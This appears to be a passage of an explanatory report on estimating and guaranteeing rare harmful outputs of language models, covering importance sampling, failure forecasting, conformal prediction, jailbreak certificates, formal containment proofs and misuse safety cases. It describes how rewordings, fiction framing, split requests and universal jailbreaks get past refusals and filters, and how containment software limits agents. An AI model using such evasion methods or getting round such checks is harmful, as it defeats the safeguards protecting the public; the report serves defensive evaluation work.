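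The change in temperature and the grader's mistakes may each explain part of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 7,400, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 74% of the requests. But Olmo 3, judged by the same grader, appeared to fail on only 17.9%. Unless the grader made many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, false alarms can explain only a small part of Llama's figure.

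Even 10,000 answers to a request can leave some risk undetected. Llama 3.1 8B never failed on 26% of requests, but by the rule of three, its failure probability on each of those could still be as high as 0.03% per attempt.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer answers

Plain sampling produces mostly safe answers, so it is an inefficient way to measure rare failures. Importance sampling is more efficient because it draws answers from another model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues used altered versions of the tested model as proposals and estimated each request's failure probability in four steps.

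1. Draw k answers from the proposal.
2. Have a grader mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, which is its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless answers count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal does so once in ten. If the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each gets a weight of 1/1,000. Among 500 answers from the proposal, we would expect about 50 harmful ones, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. If we drew the 500 answers from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

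The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because an answer that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the tested model does counts for 1/1,000 as much. This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If it produces some of them very rarely, the average is still correct, but most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

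In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also used the method on harmless but leading questions to estimate how often models flatter the user or make things up, and found that its advantage over plain sampling was greatest where such answers were rarest.

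The lowest estimates are much less certain. To check their method, Angell and colleagues compared its estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples per request, leaving out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Ten thousand plain samples are too few to confirm an estimate of one in a billion.

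The method also requires access to the tested model's weights, so in this form only the developers of a closed model could use it on that model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models without a separate reasoning stage, and only with single messages.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes each of nine successive stages, one in a billion passes them all, and a tester can estimate the share that passes each stage from a modest sample. They sample the model's internal states and score how close each is to producing a target word. They then keep the highest-scoring states, make varied copies of them and repeat the process with a higher threshold. Multiplying the shares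 that pass each stage gives the estimate.

So far, Parulekar and Liu have tested this only on tiny models with one to four layers and on single words, a much simpler task than judging whether a full answer is harmful. Existing methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, and another existing method tended to overestimate. The new method generally did better when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the method that overestimated could do better when underestimates counted much more, which may be the right weighting for catastrophic failures.

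### How rewording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the failure probability varies between wordings of the same request. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated the failure probability of every version by importance sampling. Rewording a request often changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

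The table shows the results for one request, about spreading hostility towards foreigners.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. To check for this, Angell and colleagues drew plain samples for the riskiest rewordings, and the results agreed with the estimates. The figures for the original wordings of Phi-4 and Llama are too low to check this way. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly, although Angell and colleagues judged them generally equivalent.

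A tester could therefore collect 10,000 answers to one wording of a prompt without a failure and still miss another wording that leads to failure one time in five. To estimate the risk in use, a tester has to sample different wordings as well as repeated answers.

### Predicting the riskiest request

Failure probabilities estimated for a sample of requests can help predict the risk of new ones. Suppose 1% of the requests in a test have a failure probability above 10%. If 100 new requests come from the same population, the chance that at least one is this risky is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

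Angell and colleagues applied this calculation to their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% as the test to predict results for the other 70%. The predictions were close. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects is harder.

This approach can't predict a request riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

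Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have a failure probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. Going from one request in 100 to one in 1,000 divides the size of the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold step divides it by 1.5 again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have a failure probability of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, even though the riskiest request in a test of 1,000 would typically fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

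Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability f to a score, −log(−log f). For the riskiest requests, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Tests of the method used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests per substance. Sampling enough answers to all of these would have taken too much computation, so most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The models tested, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their versions before assistant training.

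When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

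The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Each forecast estimates the threshold that one request in n exceeds, and the riskiest of n requests is above that threshold about 63% of the time. Even perfect forecasts would be too low that often, so these forecasts seem to lean towards caution.

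A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

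The combined risk of many requests can matter more than the risk of the worst one. If users send 100,000 requests that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test requests. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

All these forecasts assume that the requests a model receives in use come from the same population as those in the test. Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests but not the kind. Real attackers change their requests when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve, so the riskiest requests in use may be unlike any in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with data from actual use, which would help with gradual changes, but a sudden change in what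 attackers try could still cause harm before the forecasts are updated. The results also depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest.

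## Can any method guarantee behaviour in every case?

Forecasts of rare failures can be wrong, so some researchers look for mathematical guarantees instead. In statistics, a marginal guarantee limits the average error rate over a population of cases, while a conditional guarantee limits the chance of error in each case.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range, such as 10–15 mmHg, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With a 95% average guarantee, the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. A per-case guarantee would give each patient a 95% chance of a correct range, whatever their age or medical history.

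### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a popular way to get an average guarantee from any model. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. For example, if a model answers four-option questions, we might want the set to contain the right option 90% of the time.

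1. **Hold out calibration cases.** Take 19 questions with known answers that the model didn't see in training.
2. **Score them.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. **Take a quantile.** Sort the scores and pick the 18th smallest. (With n cases, the rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) Suppose this score is 0.8.
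4. **Build the set.** For a new question, keep every option with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the four options 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

If the new question comes from the same pool as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of containing the right option. This requires only that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. The 90% figure holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor model will produce sets too large to be much use.

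The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets we might have drawn. The long-run share of prediction sets that contain the right answer is called the coverage. With only 19 calibration questions, it could easily be anywhere from 74% to 99%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 questions, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in a group

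Suppose a medical model answers 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them about rare diseases. If the sets contain the right answer for 8,500 of the 9,000 ordinary questions and 500 of the 1,000 rare-disease questions, coverage is 90% overall but only 50% for rare diseases. This can easily happen because all questions share one threshold and the right answers to hard questions tend to have high scores, so the sets leave them out more often.

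In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) found such gaps with a small, older Llama model. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the method kept those that a separate scoring system rated highly enough. A set counted as covered if at least one answer in it was right. Ye and colleagues then tried thresholds that were looser for questions that showed signs of being harder. The table gives coverage in percent, and its last column uses the more cautious of their two versions. The synthetic data came from a simulation.

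| Data | Target | Overall, one threshold | Worst group, one threshold | Worst group, varying thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 88.8 |
| TriviaQA | 75 | 74.9 | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| Synthetic | 90 | 90.2 | 57.4 | 89.1 |

The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below its true value, so chance may explain part of the gap on GSM8K, where the worst group's coverage had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The gap in the synthetic data, which had 10,000 test cases in ten groups, is much too large to be due to chance.

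### Why no method can cover every case

Varying the threshold helps groups, but no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual question without assumptions about the data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this. Without such assumptions, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage on every question would have to include each option, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. On a four-option question, the average set would contain at least 3.6 options. If the answer were a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the ranges would be infinitely wide.

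To see why, suppose a method leaves out option D more than 10% of the time on some question. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that D is the right answer to this question and to a tiny cluster of nearly identical ones. The calibration data will almost never include a question from this cluster, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method leaves out D equally often in both. Since D is right in the second world, the method's coverage on this question is below 90% there. A method that guarantees 90% coverage on every question in every possible world must therefore include D at least 90% of the time, and the same argument applies to A, B and C.

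Vovk points out an exception when the calibration data contain the same input many times, because one can then calibrate on those cases alone. A company that sends one fixed prompt thousands of times a day can do something similar by grading a sample of the answers. If it finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper confidence limit on the failure rate for that prompt. The theorems don't strictly apply to language models, because prompts consist of a limited number of tokens and so any prompt could recur. But most long messages are so unlikely to appear in the calibration data that the argument works almost as well.

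Lei and Wasserman show that coverage can approach the target for every case as the data grow, if the chances of different outcomes change smoothly from one case to the next. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because ordinary rewordings sharply changed the failure probability in tests by Angell and colleagues.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because a group that large with more than 5% errors would by itself push the overall error rate above 0.5%. This makes the ranges very wide, but they proved that no method can do substantially better. Giving the same protection to every group that makes up at least one request in 1,000 would require an overall error rate of at most 0.005%. By the formula in step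 3, setting a threshold for that rate would take at least 19,999 calibration cases.

### Groups named in advance

The result of Barber and colleagues covers every possible group, including strange ones that nobody would think to check. But a guarantee is possible for a few groups named in advance. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, so its overall error rate might be 5%. Calibrating separately for men and women brings the error rate in each group to 5% or less.

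Newer methods extend this idea. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) also covers changes in the mix of cases, if the user specifies the possible changes beforehand. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes guarantees for such pre-specified changes as partly avoiding the impossibility results.

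These guarantees require enough data for each group: a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases per group. With nine, even a cutoff set at the highest score covers a new case just 90% of the time on average. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that coverage of predictions for Alzheimer's patients fell to about 60% in groups with a single calibration patient. The sets can also become significantly larger than necessary, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports for one method with group guarantees.

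A developer can list groups such as "requests about chemistry" or "requests in Thai", but a new kind of attack will not be on the list.

### Deleting claims and refusing requests

Written answers have no fixed list of options, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies conformal prediction to the separate claims in an answer. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. With a 90% target, at least 90% of answers should then contain no false claims.

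Getting a guarantee often requires deleting most of the answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the method kept an average of 24% of the claims at the 90% level with the standard scores and 39% with better scores. On short biographies, coverage with a single threshold also varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page.

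An answer with no claims counts as error-free, so a method can meet its target by deleting every claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets led to many empty or uninformative answers, even when the models had reference texts.

Refusing to answer has a similar cost. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 requests wrong and we want at most 10% errors among the answers it gives. Even if it refused only requests that it would have got wrong, it would have to refuse 16, which leaves 8 errors in 84 answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general minimum:

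share refused ≥ (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

For this example, the formula gives a minimum refusal rate of 15.6%. On a set of open-ended factual questions where five small models had an average error rate of 80%, the minimum at the same target was 78%. Only an assessor that ranked failures perfectly could reach this minimum, so real assessors have to refuse more.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

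Conformal guarantees hold only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The answers missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, even when the threshold adapted after each result. A stricter monitor, which also saw the right answer after each case, certified none of the 16. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to other models' answers, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

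Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, surrounded multiple-choice questions with misleading text, and coverage for four small open models fell from 90% to 74%. When they combined the four models into one predictor, its overall coverage was 76%, but coverage fell from 87% to 47% in a group of questions on which it was already unsure. They also showed that an attacker who targeted a tenth of the questions could lower coverage on those by 40 points while overall coverage fell by only 4, so a company that monitored the average might not notice.

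Attackers break exchangeability on purpose. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) trained a small classifier to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes. The classifier was 79% accurate on ordinary prompts but 59% accurate on prompts reworded to evade safeguards.

### Certificates for one prompt

Some methods guarantee a result for a particular input and for every small change to it within a defined set, even if an attacker chooses the change. Randomised smoothing, a method first used for images, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote on their labels. If the vote is clear enough, no sufficiently small change to the input can reverse it.

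For text, the noise can be random word deletion. Suppose a filter classifies a 50-word request as harmful or harmless by majority vote over many random selections of 10 of its words. If an attacker replaces two words, the probability that a selection includes neither is 40/50 × 39/49, or 64%, so at most 36% of the votes can change. If 95% of the votes were for "harmful" before the change, at least 59% still are, and the result stays the same. With three replaced words, almost half the votes could change, so a majority for "harmful" is no longer guaranteed.

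*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of calculation, counting only changes to tokens that carry meaning. It describes how keeping fewer tokens lets the filter withstand more replacements but makes a harmful request harder to recognise. In the 50-word example, selections of five words would withstand up to five replacements if 95% of those selections still led to the right verdict. The filter must also run many times on each request, and because the votes are a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

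*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method, erase-and-check, that guarantees a filter will detect certain altered requests. It deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if any of them is flagged. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would flag by itself. One of the versions checked will be the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it. This takes 21 checks. If the attacker could insert up to three tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt would need about 167,000 checks. Each check can also wrongly flag a harmless prompt. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts, though errors on such similar texts probably overlap a lot, which would lower that figure.

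SmoothLLM, another defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of a safe response, at least five out of ten will be safe 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this falls to 37%, slightly worse than a single attempt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that SmoothLLM's formal guarantee, or certificate, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows for a small chance that the attack still works, estimated from data on known attacks. This certificate is more realistic, but it still depends on new attacks resembling the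 old ones.

None of these certificates covers ordinary paraphrase. Rewording a 50-word request can easily replace 30 words, far more than the two in the example above, and the erased versions of a reworded prompt won't include the original. The deletion certificate also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, so if the filter wrongly labels a dangerous request as safe, every variant the certificate covers will get the same wrong label.

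### Proofs about the model itself

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets a precise requirement for every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the requirement might be that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% never changes the label.

No general test can determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. Some computer scientists have argued that nobody could therefore ever prove a superintelligent system safe, since it could run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects that this doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. The question is therefore whether a proof is practical for a given system.

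No method can currently guarantee the behaviour of a large neural network in every case. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and a verifier may have to consider both states of each unit that the allowed changes to the input could switch. Thirty such units already give more than a billion combinations. Large language models have millions of units. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, reports that standard methods run out of memory on networks of about 170,000 units unless they use graphics processors.

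A proof also needs an exact requirement, which faster computers wouldn't provide. "The label stays the same when the pixels change slightly" is exact, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, or of two requests that mean the same thing.

### Fixed rules outside the model

It is much easier to prove what the software around a model will allow. If an agent can act only through a set of tools, and none of them can make a payment, the agent can't make a payment, whatever the prompt or the model's reasoning.

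In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this idea into a formal proof. They treat the AI as able to request any action, and prove that the surrounding software enforces a given policy on every possible request. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small open framework for building agents. The proof does not depend on the model's behaviour, so it would still hold if a company replaced the model or an attacker took control of its output.

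A proof that software will block an action can guarantee this in every case, but only for actions the software can recognise and block. The proof also covers only the routes included in its description of the system. For example, an agent without a payment tool might still pay for something through a web browser, or persuade a person to do it.

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't make its answers harmless. A rule can limit an agent to emailing approved addresses, but it can't detect bad medical advice in the email. A chatbot's text can itself be harmful, and the only fixed rule certain to prevent a dangerous answer is one that blocks all answers.

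### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proofs from software to the effects of AI on the world. A system of this kind would have three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states what must or must not happen
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof or a comparable assurance that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model

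The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than can really occur, as a precaution.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a proof based on a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. His objection seems right for harms that depend on what people do. A proof that a chemistry answer is harmless would need a world model that predicts what any reader might do with it. The objection is weaker for a machine in a closed setting, where engineers can already describe most of what matters.

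Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. In a comment on it, Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe systems, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. He expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful, so proofs would be both easier to produce and more necessary. Moon and Varshney's work supports the first prediction, since they used AI agents to write the specification and the proof for PocketFlow. They also restricted what information the agents could share, to keep them from writing a specification that was true by definition.

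Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model more accurate, however. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. The commenter supported the plan to monitor systems while they run, but noted that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A reply defended a narrower use of the proposal, in which AI helps make ordinary software more secure. The requirements for such software can be exact, and the proofs don't need a model of how people behave.

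## When can a safety decision rest on an average rate?

No current method can guarantee what a language model will do with every request, so people who release, buy or regulate models have to rely on weaker evidence. That evidence is usually an average, such as the share of hazardous requests a model refuses, and an average is enough for many decisions.

### The expected-harm argument

A regulator doesn't decide what happens to one request. It chooses a policy, such as allowing a model on the market, that applies to millions of them. A government that sets a speed limit is in the same position, and it doesn't need to know which drivers will crash. It needs an estimate of the total harm:

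expected harm = number of cases × failure rate × harm per failure

If a model handles a million requests a year, fails on 0.1% of them, and each failure costs someone $10, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. The regulator can compare this with the model's benefits and with the alternative. If people doing the same work failed on 0.5% of requests, they would cause $50,000 of harm.

Only the average failure rate enters this formula, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the failures are related. Model A from the first section fails at random and model B always fails on the same items, but both have the same expected number of failures over a large population of requests. On this view, it's a mistake to demand a guarantee for each request, because no doctor or call centre could meet that demand either.

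A safety decision can rest on an average failure rate if total harm is the sum of the harms from individual failures, no single failure is catastrophic, the tested cases resemble the real ones, and nobody seeks out the cases where the model fails.

### How well do these conditions hold?

The harm from errors often depends on when they happen and whom they affect, as well as how many there are. If a payment assistant makes 1,000 errors spread over a year, staff can correct about three a day. If it makes all 1,000 in one afternoon, the staff fall behind and some customers miss their rent. Such clusters are plausible because one model serves many customers at once, and an upgrade can change its answers for all of them on the same day. Errors may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as speakers of one language, which most of us would consider worse than the same number spread evenly.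 A regulator could address both problems by estimating the harm of a bad day separately and setting a limit for each group, but the decision would then rest on several rates and a view of how failures cluster.

The expected harm from a catastrophe is easy to calculate if its rate is known, but very low rates are hard to measure. If a model answers a million requests a year and one in a trillion leads to a million deaths, the expected harm is one death a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 trillion trials without a failure to support a rate that low. A test of 100,000 trials without a failure would leave the expected harm anywhere between zero and 30 million deaths a year. Small losses also average out over time, so a company can pay for them out of what it saves elsewhere, which isn't possible with an irreversible catastrophe.

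Test requests are rarely a random sample of real ones. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that the relevant population of requests depends on how the model is used. They also found that accounting for correlations between prompts can change model rankings on major benchmarks.

One remedy is to measure the failure rate for each type of request and weight each rate by how common that type is in actual use. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of English requests and 2% of Thai ones. On a test that is 99% English and 1% Thai, its failure rate is about 0.12%. For a company with equal numbers of both, it is 1.05%, almost nine times as high. This method can't help with types of request that the test left out. For those, the company can start with a small launch and grade a random sample of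 real answers, if it can tolerate the early failures.

The condition that nobody selects the failing cases no longer holds once someone attacks the model. A safety decision can still use attackers' average success rate, but that rate has to be measured per attacker, not per message. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives results from a competition in which 4,508 people tried to make 26 models misbehave. They succeeded with 2.8% of 5.7 million messages, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once.

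The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have succeeded. But 1,179 people produced all 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each. Some participants probably sent few messages, and someone who finds a method that works can reuse it. An attacker can also publish the method, which would make even a success rate per attacker out of date.

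### A refund assistant

Two hypothetical decisions show why these conditions matter. In the first, a shop wants an AI assistant to handle refunds. Each year the shop receives 200,000 refund requests that its rules don't allow. In a test with 10,000 such requests, the assistant refused 9,990, or 99.9%.

The shop should therefore expect to grant about 200 refunds by mistake a year, which would cost $6,000 at an average of $30 each. Allowing for chance in the test, the 95% confidence interval for that cost is about $2,900 to $11,000. Paying staff $2 to check each request would cost $400,000 a year.

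The assistant is cheaper unless its real failure rate is above 6.7%, 67 times the measured rate. Because this margin is so wide, it hardly matters that the test requests were somewhat unrealistic or that the assistant fails on the same requests every time.

Customers might still discover a wording that works and share it. The shop can limit the loss by allowing one automatic refund per account, of at most $50. If 5,000 customers used the trick, the shop would lose at most $250,000, which is still less than the staff would cost. The shop would also see refunds rising and could switch the assistant off.

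### A request for help with a weapon

Suppose another model refuses 99.9% of test requests for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. Its developer has to decide whether refusals alone are enough protection. Suppose also that 100 people a year want help with one particular step in making such a weapon, and each is willing to ask 500 times.

If every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, each of the 100 people has a 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, chance of getting an answer in 500 attempts, so the expected number who get one is about 39. But the 0.1% could also come from one request in 1,000 that always succeeds. In that case, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gets help with this step and a 0.1% chance that all 100 do, so the expected number is 0.1. The same refusal rate therefore fits two expected numbers that differ by a factor of almost 400. Finding out which is closer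 requires testing this request many times in many wordings.

A person who gets an answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and has to avoid getting caught. Suppose that each person who gets the answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that they couldn't have managed without it, and that the attack kills 10,000 people. Each person helped then adds one expected death, so the 39 people add 39 expected deaths a year. If the remaining steps are so hard that the chance is one in a million, the total falls to about 0.4. No refusal benchmark measures this chance, and experts can only estimate it roughly.

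The formula for expected harm still applies, but here the result depends mostly on quantities that the 99.9% doesn't include. In the refund example, the developer could multiply one measured rate by known costs.

### What extra safeguards add

Developers seldom rely on refusals alone. Suppose this developer also bans an account after ten attempts. A person with one account then has only a 1% chance of getting the answer. With fifty accounts, they could still make all 500 attempts, so how much the ban helps depends on how well the developer's identity check stops people from opening multiple accounts.

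The developer could also add a filter that blocks harmful answers. Suppose it misses 1% of them in general. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a harmful answer gets past both the model's refusals and the filter on one attempt in 100,000. But the filter may miss a much larger share of the harmful answers this model gives. The table shows the expected number of people, out of 100, who get the answer if the model's failures are independent from one attempt to the next.

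| Safeguards in addition to refusals | Filter misses 1% of what the model lets through | Filter misses 50% of what the model lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39 |
| Ban after ten attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Filter | 0.5 | 22 |
| Filter and ban | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The figure that matters is the filter's failure rate on the answers that the model lets through:

chance that both fail = chance that the model fails × chance that the filter fails when the model has failed

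This second probability is probably high. The same company often builds both layers from similar models and data. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model, such as presenting it as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, may also hide it from the filter.

Two layers can fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, even if their errors on any one wording are independent. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time on the same 1% of wordings and never on the others. Each then has an average failure rate of 0.1%, and multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million attempts. The actual joint failure rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

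A ban or an identity check acts on the person rather than the text, so clever wording is less likely to defeat it. But the attackers with the best wordings may also be the ones with false identities. A developer can test the filter on answers that got past the model, and let testers attack the whole system at once, rather than guess whether the safeguards fail independently.

### A safety case built on effort

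A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a set threshold.

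The evidence comes from measuring how much time it takes to get past the safeguards.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps towards the harm.
2. Paid testers, called a red team, try to get answers. The developer records how long they spend and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses its results to add time for each account ban.
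4. The developer converts the total time into a risk.

In the last step, Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful attempt and the average chance of success. The average chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards make answers take longer to get, but they don't change what a person can achieve with a given number of them.

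Suppose 20 people a year start such a project, and anyone who gets 120 answers has a 5% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, they can get two useful answers a day, so getting 120 takes 60 days. If 40% of them would persist that long, we expect 20 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4 successes a year. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the project takes 120 days. If only 10% would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI to find how many the assistant adds.

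This calculation doesn't include the refusal rate. A model that refuses 99.9% of requests could do worse than one that refuses only 95%, if people can easily find and reuse the wording that gets past the first model but need days of new work for each success against the second.

The method makes six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because a technique posted online helps everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, giving users an easy way to reword any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. In their example, which uses illustrative time periods, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, and the developer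 has promised to respond within one month, restricting access if necessary.

The safety case uses an expected value for its main claim, effort for its measurements and a worst case for sudden failures. It works best for harms that take many requests over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues say that it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm, so it would not cover the weapon example above if the person lacked only a single answer.

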